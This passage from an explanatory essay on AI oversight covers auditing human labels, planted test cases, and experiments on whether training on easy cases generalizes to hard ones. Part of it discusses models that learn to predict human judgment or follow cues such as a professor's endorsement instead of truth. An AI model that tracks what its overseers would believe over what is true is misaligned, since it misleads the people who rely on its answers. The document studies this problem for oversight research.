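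Suppose overseers label 100 out of 1,000 cases, and a developer sends experts a random 100 of the 900 they skipped. Each skipped case then has a one-in-nine chance of getting a label, so the developer can give each expert label a weight of nine. If the model is right on 60 of the 100 sampled cases, its accuracy on all the skipped cases is probably between 50% and 70%. The developer can also train on the expert labels, though the unequal weights add noise. For estimating an average, the 200 labels from overseers and experts would be about as informative as 122 equally weighted ones.

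A random check works less well if the experts can't settle every case. Suppose they settle 60 of the 100, and the model is right on 45 of those. Its accuracy on the whole sample could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. A sample of 100 can also miss rare flaws, and the experts may share the overseers' misconceptions.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with patients whose neurological recovery nobody can observe. It evaluates the certain cases with ordinary accuracy measures and the uncertain ones with experts' guesses about what would have happened. Keeping the two results separate shows how much of an evaluation depends on guesses.

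Checking only skipped cases would not reveal the 30 mislabelled falsehoods, because annotators had labelled them confidently. Developers should therefore also check a random sample of the confident labels. If they checked 50 of the 300, they would find about five errors on average, and they might notice that all of them involved fluent statements. This assumes that the experts are not fooled by fluency too.

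Waiting for later events can expose errors that everyone shares, because the answer no longer depends on anyone's judgment. If a program that every reviewer approved corrupts a database, they were all wrong. But a program they rejected will probably never run, so later events reveal wrong approvals much more often than wrong rejections. A lack of trouble is also weak evidence that a program is sound. If one in five programs with a subtle flaw causes visible trouble within a year, 80 of 100 such programs that were wrongly approved will still look sound at the end of it.

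Some outcomes also take too long to observe or leave out part of what people are judging. Allegheny County's data followed children for two years, and an AI developer might replace its model several times in that period. The data recorded only whether a child was placed outside the home, while hotline staff consider a broader range of harms.

Developers can get answers sooner by planting cases, like the hidden test items in Shah and Zhou's payment scheme. A batch of fluent falsehoods would soon reveal the error in the earlier example. Planted cases can also show whether annotators skip some kinds of case more than others, but only for the kinds developers think to include.

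Results on planted cases can be misleading if natural ones are harder. Suppose developers plant 50 bugs in a large program, and reviewers find 40 of them along with 80 natural bugs. If reviewers find natural bugs at the same 80% rate, the program had about 100 natural bugs, and 20 remain. If they find only 40% of natural bugs, it had about 200, and 120 remain. Developers can't tell from the planted bugs which estimate is right, so they would need an independent search of at least part of the program.

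## Whether training on easy cases carries over to hard ones

Correct labels on easy cases are of little use unless training on them also improves a model's answers to hard ones. Researchers call this improvement *easy-to-hard generalization*. They have tested it on puzzles, exams and programming problems, where they can look up the right answers to the hard cases afterwards. The results for large language models in late 2023 and early 2024 were mostly encouraging. Later experiments showed less transfer, and in some of them the models tracked something other than truth.

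### Chess puzzles and exam questions

Chess puzzles come with a good measure of how hard they are for people. On the website Lichess, each attempt counts as a game between the person and the puzzle, and both have an Elo rating that rises when they win. Under the standard formula, someone with even odds of solving a puzzle rated 1200 would solve only about 1% of puzzles rated 2000.

Burns and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family to find the best first move in chess puzzles. They used up to 50,000 puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300. The training improved the models' overall performance on the test set, mainly through gains on easy puzzles. The gains often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, but on those rated 2000 or more, the models did about as well as before or slightly worse. The models had already been trained on many games between strong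 players, so they had less to gain from any further training on chess.

Most language benchmarks have no human difficulty ratings, so Burns and colleagues counted a question as easy if even small models reliably answered it. They trained models on correct labels for questions below a difficulty cutoff, keeping the number of examples fixed. Accuracy generally rose as they raised the cutoff to include harder questions, but large models trained only on easy questions still often did well. In a preliminary test, the team had GPT-4 judge which questions were easier and trained on the easiest 30% or 50%. The training carried over well to harder questions, but GPT-4's ratings were noisy and may have let some hard questions into the easy set.

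Hase and colleagues reported stronger transfer in January 2024. They used six human measures of difficulty: school grade, expert rating, the kind of thinking required, the number of reasoning steps, and the lengths of the question and the answer. A seventh measured how badly smaller models predicted the right answer. In the main experiments, they showed Llama-2-70b eight or ten solved examples in its prompt, then tested it on hard questions. They also tried two ways of training on 160 examples.

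Their measure of success is the *supervision gap recovered* (SGR):

SGR = (accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none)

All three accuracies are for hard questions. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 57% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, the SGR is 0.7. Unlike the performance gap recovered, the SGR uses the strong model's accuracy without any labels as its baseline, so skills the model could already show don't count as gains from the labels.

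| Questions | What made some of them hard | SGR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | Grade level | 0.96 | 0.86 to 1.06 |
| School science | Expert rating | 0.98 | 0.62 to 1.34 |
| School science | Kind of thinking required | 1.00 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| Science and mathematics | College instead of high school | 0.97 | 0.38 to 1.56 |
| General knowledge | Number of facts to combine | 0.72 | −0.21 to 1.65 |
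| School mathematics | Number of reasoning steps | 0.79 | 0.19 to 1.39 |

Hase and colleagues summarize these results as recovering 70% to 100% of the gap, but that range leaves out the uncertainty. On the general-knowledge questions, given the uncertainty in the data, easy examples may have recovered none of the gap. The intervals are wide partly because the gaps are small. Across all the school science questions, the model was right 86% of the time with no examples and 92% with ten, so the whole gap was about six points.

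Transfer weakened as the examples became much easier than the test. On college questions, the SGR was 0.74 with eighth-grade examples and 0.57 with third-grade ones, so even the third-grade examples still helped a lot.

Ten such questions are unlikely to have taught the model college science. Hase and colleagues think the examples drew out knowledge it already had. To test whether the model had merely learned from the examples how to lay out an answer, they tried trivially simple questions in the same format. Accuracy on hard questions still depended on how difficult the examples were, so format was not the whole explanation. Less pretraining may also explain why older models behaved differently. Hase and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Swabha Swayamdipta and others in which BERT, a much smaller language model, did worse on commonsense questions after training on easy examples than after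 training on hard ones.

The researchers could not check whether the test questions had appeared in the models' pretraining data, so some correct answers may have come from memory. They also caution that their results may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort can settle, such as unsolved scientific problems.

In an experiment that bears directly on human labels, they added errors to the training labels, mislabelling hard questions at twice the rate of easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions than training on hard ones did.

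### An evaluator trained on easier mathematics

Even if a model trained on easy problems cannot solve hard ones, overseers might be able to train an evaluator on easy problems and use its scores to guide a separate solver, as Leike suggested to Filan. Sun and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics problems rated 1 to 5 for difficulty. They trained evaluators and solvers on levels 1 to 3 and tested them on all five levels.

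They first used the evaluator to choose among many attempts at the same problem. In *weighted voting*, each attempt counts as a vote for its final answer, weighted by the evaluator's score. Suppose three attempts reach the answer 12 and score 0.2 each, while two reach 15 and score 0.7 each. In a plain majority vote 12 wins, but in the weighted vote 15 wins by 1.4 to 0.6.

A solver with 34 billion parameters got 52.5% of the test problems right using weighted voting over 1,024 attempts per problem. Similar solvers got 43% to 46% using plain majority voting over 256 attempts. The advantage of weighted voting was larger on the harder problems, so Sun and colleagues conclude that evaluators carry over to hard problems better than solvers do.

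They then used the evaluator's scores as rewards to train a smaller solver. The best result was 34.0% overall, above the previous best of 33.0% for a comparable solver trained on all five levels. The table converts their percentages into numbers of problems, for solvers that started from two collections of worked solutions.

| Training of the solver | First collection: easy solved (of 238) | First collection: hard solved (of 262) | Second collection: easy solved | Second collection: hard solved |
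|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 67 | 32 | 105 | 39 |
| Adding reinforcement learning on easy problems, with rewards for right answers | 100 | 37 | 121 | 40 |
| Adding reinforcement learning on all problems, with the evaluator's scores | 108 | 39 | 128 | 42 |

Nearly all the improvement came on easy problems. Compared with rewarding right answers to easy problems, using the evaluator and adding hard problems produced only two more correct solutions to hard problems in each case, which could easily be chance. With another training method, a version of direct preference optimization, adding hard problems reduced the number of hard problems solved from 42 to 28.

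The evaluator therefore seems more useful for choosing among a solver's attempts than for teaching it to solve harder problems. Programming results also support using an evaluator to choose. Sun and colleagues trained an evaluator on introductory exercises and had it choose the best of 16 programs for each of 300 interview-level problems. The chosen program passed every test on 10.7% of the problems, compared with 6.0% for a single program from the same solver.

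### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

In November 2025, Kordi and colleagues found much less transfer. They took thousands of language models' answers from a public leaderboard and used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for models. They split each of six datasets into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters separately on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine.

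Training helped most on questions similar in difficulty to the training questions. The benefit shrank as the difficulty gap grew, and with large gaps, accuracy sometimes fell below the model's accuracy without training. This happened both from easy to hard and from hard to easy. On one set of reasoning problems, models trained on the hardest tenth got worse at easy ones. Results also varied by dataset. On school mathematics, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer but the Llama models showed almost none.

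Kordi and colleagues say their results conflict with earlier work partly because difficulty was measured differently. Hase and colleagues relied mostly on human measures, and a question that is easy for people can be hard for models. One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It was in the hardest tenth for models, and Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got it wrong. A postgraduate question about a method of depositing thin films was in the easiest tenth of its dataset. Training examples chosen by school grade are therefore likely to include some that are hard for models, which would make transfer look better than if every example were easy for them.

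This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also found strong transfer with their seventh measure, which was based on models' predictions. But they sorted questions only into easy, medium and hard, a coarser comparison than that of Kordi and colleagues, who could train on the easiest tenth and test on the hardest. Hase and colleagues also saw transfer weaken as the gap in difficulty grew.

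The two teams also used different measures. Kordi and colleagues report how much accuracy changed, while the SGR compares the gain from easy examples with the gain from hard ones. If a model scores 90% without training and 90.5% after training on either kind, the SGR is 1 but the gain is only half a point. Kordi and colleagues used models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, which may have left less ability for new examples to draw out. They found almost no gain on school science from training on any group of questions. They also retrained all of a model's weights on as few as 76 examples, which is more likely to damage existing skills than putting ten examples in a prompt.

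Human difficulty matters for overseers because they can label only cases that people find easy. Those cases would probably be a mixture of easy and hard for models. The results of Kordi and colleagues therefore don't show that training on human-labelled easy cases fails to help with the rest. The results are more worrying if the cases people skip are also much harder for models, as may be true of unsolved research problems.

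Transfer can also fail when a problem stays the same and only its form changes. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) trained models to work out the shortest time a job could take if some steps could overlap. They presented the same problems as ordinary text, graphs or code. Training only on graphs or code did not reliably help with the text versions. But a small model trained first on graphs and then on text got 78% of the text problems right, compared with 70% after the same amount of training on text alone. Developers who take easy cases from a formal, checkable version of a task may therefore still need some labels in the form that the hard cases take.

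### When another feature stands out more than truth

The benchmarks in these experiments may have been unusually favourable. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested transfer under three conditions they expect in real use: something other than truth stands out in the data, nearly all the examples are of one kind, and the model cannot know the answers to some questions.

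Canavan and colleagues mostly used *linear probes*, which compute a score from a weighted sum of the numbers inside a model as it processes a claim. For the easy-to-hard method, they chose the weights using labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Other methods used no labels. One chooses weights that give a claim and its denial confident, opposite scores, since only one of them can be true. Another prompts the model to label some examples, then includes those labels when prompting it to label more. For comparison, they also trained probes on correct labels from the hard task.

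The first test used pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. The researchers added a line to the prompt in which a professor endorses the answer from one solution, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for most methods. Adding odd punctuation to one solution changed accuracy by less than five points for most methods, and rewriting one in another tense changed accuracy by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the models represent a person's agreement more prominently than punctuation or tense, so the methods are more likely to pick it up by mistake.

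They saw a similar pattern with statements by public figures that fact-checkers had rated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than factual accuracy, as they should. When it asked whether the statement was correct, every method's answers still matched political leaning better, except those from combinations of many unlabelled probes. When asked to identify sexually explicit online comments, most methods identified toxic comments at least as well as explicit ones.

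The easy-to-hard method did best in one test of the second condition. The task was to tell harmless sequences of computer commands from ones that download and run malware, when 99% or all of the unlabelled examples were harmless. The method's probe was trained on number comparisons, so this imbalance could not affect it. With Llama 3.1 70B, the larger of two models, the probe had a discrimination score of 0.87, while no other method scored above 0.75. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored only 0.67.

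For the third condition, the researchers mixed solutions to mathematics problems with claims about what society ought to do, such as how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give the mathematics very high or very low scores and keep the political claims near the middle. They measured this as the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics:

relative confidence = ½ Var(M) / (½ Var(M) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (mean of M − mean of P)²)

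Here M stands for the scores on mathematics and P for those on political claims. The measure is 50% if the two sets of scores look alike and approaches 100% if every political claim's score equals the average mathematics score. It was below 60% for every method that lacked correct labels for the task. If the two averages are equal, a result below 60% means the scores on political claims varied at least 82% as widely as those on mathematics. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions with a discrimination score above 0.8, but still scored political opinions as if they were about as clearly true or false as arithmetic.

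One weakness of the measure is that it also falls when a method gives the two kinds of claim different average scores. One of the unlabelled probes did this, separating the claims largely by dataset. That is also a failure, but a different one from overconfidence. Canavan and colleagues concede that the mixture was unrealistic and made such separation easier.

The first remedy they tried was to train a probe on labelled easy cases and unlabelled hard cases together, in the hope that the labels would rule out irrelevant features. The second was to combine many probes, in case at least one had learned to detect truth. Both sometimes helped, but not reliably.

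These results cast doubt on the last premise but do not refute it. The models were fairly small by current standards and had to judge each claim without first reasoning in writing. The researchers used only probes and prompts, so they did not test training that adjusts the whole model. Their easy examples also came from a different task, comparing two numbers, which has little in common with checking a politician's claim. Overseers would label easy cases from the task itself, and those labels could rule out political leaning as an explanation if they included true and false statements from both sides.

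### Truth and what a careful person would say

Better examples can rule out features such as political leaning, but no easy example can rule out "what a careful person would say". Overseers are by definition reliably right on easy cases, so this feature gives the same labels as "what is true" on all of them. The two features correspond to the human simulator and the direct translator, respectively, in the example of the diamond and the cameras.

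Bayes' theorem shows why adding more easy labels does not help:

P(truth | labels) / P(human judgment | labels) = P(truth) / P(human judgment) × P(labels | truth) / P(labels | human judgment)

The last fraction is 1 when both rules predict the same labels, so even a million easy cases do not change the odds. If labels match the right rule 99% of the time, one correct label on a case that careful people get wrong multiplies the odds in favour of truth by 99, while a label that records a typical human mistake divides them by 99. Neural networks do not literally apply this formula, but ordinary training on labels also rewards only agreement with the labels. It therefore cannot favour one of two rules that fit equally well, and the outcome depends on which rule the model learns more readily.

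"A careful person" can also mean different things. Someone with ten minutes, someone with a week, and a team of experts may all agree on the easy cases but give three different answers to a hard one. Labels on easy cases don't determine which of them the model learns to imitate. A model that learned to imitate the experts might be very useful and still repeat whatever mistakes they share.

Most of the encouraging experiments could not have detected this problem. Careful people write the answers to exam questions, so a model that had learned to predict the examiner's answers would get full marks. An SGR near 1 on college science shows that the model went beyond the level of its examples, but not that it would go beyond the people who wrote the test. The hardest chess puzzles are a partial exception, since most people miss the best move. Training on easy puzzles did not help with those, although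 the models may have lacked the skill to solve them.

### Whether models already represent truth prominently

Defenders of easy-to-hard generalization can reply that the two rules may not start out equally likely. Hase and colleagues suggest that a few easy examples work well because they lead the model to use an internal representation of truth, which would be the same for easy and hard questions. Keeping track of what is true would help a model predict text about science, history and computer programs. If the model already has such a representation, the labels only need to identify it.

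Burns and colleagues provide some support for this. When they trained large models on a smaller model's labels, accuracy often rose at first and then fell as they began to copy the labels' errors. This suggests that the right answers were easier to learn than the errors. Among these models, the larger ones copied fewer errors, although the training rewarded all of them for copying.

They also tested how easily a linear probe could read the right answers from a model's internal state. Probes fitted to correct labels were right 72% of the time on average. After the researchers trained the whole model on the weak, partly wrong labels, new probes fitted to correct labels were right 78% of the time. Training on the partly wrong labels had made the right answers easier to read, but the probes still had to be fitted to correct labels.

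However, keeping track of what people believe should also help a model predict human writing, since beliefs shape what people write. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may therefore be too optimistic, because their large models had never been trained to predict a small model's mistakes. In the tests by Canavan and colleagues, political leaning and a professor's opinion often influenced answers that should have depended only on the truth.

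They also warn that the models had probably seen people doing many of the benchmark tasks, which may have made the skills easy to draw out. To partly address this, they took a model that had learned from pictures without any labels and trained a classifier on its internal features, using labels from an older system that was right 56.6% of the time. The classifier reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% after training on correct labels. So weak labels can draw out knowledge that a model has never seen anyone put into words. But the older system was not a person, and people are good at sorting photographs.

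### Experiments that could tell the two apart

A direct test needs hard cases on which careful people are usually wrong but the truth is known. One example is the exponent of matrix multiplication, which many experts expected to be 2 before the computer-checked proof of 9/4 in November 2026. Researchers could collect such surprises from mathematics, from experiments with unexpected results and from forecasts that most specialists got wrong. They would have to use models trained before the answers came out.

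A model might answer such a question wrongly because it learned to imitate people or because it cannot work out the correct answer. To tell which, researchers could train a second copy of the model on correct labels for similar surprising cases. Suppose experts are right on 20% of the test questions and the second copy on 70%. If the copy trained on easy cases gets 65%, it is probably giving the correct answer to most of the questions it can answer. If it gets 25% and makes the same mistakes as the experts, it has probably learned to predict their judgment. If both copies get 25%, the test provides little evidence about which rule the model learned.

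The easy labels should also come from the human overseers, rather than from researchers or datasets as in these experiments. No one has yet let overseers choose which cases to judge within a hard task, trained a model on their judgments, and tested it on the cases they skipped. Burns and colleagues suggest a similar test for a later stage of their work, checking whether their findings hold when third-grade children supervise the strongest models.

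Researchers could also repeat the professor test with larger models, training that adjusts the whole model, and easy examples from the same task. People can see when the professor is wrong on an easy problem. A few dozen labels from such problems would give the model evidence that it should not simply follow the professor, and researchers could then use the hard problems to test whether it had learned this. This approach would work for any source of error that developers can identify and that people can recognize on easy cases, but not for mistakes that careful people make only on hard cases, because no easy label can teach the model that those are mistakes.
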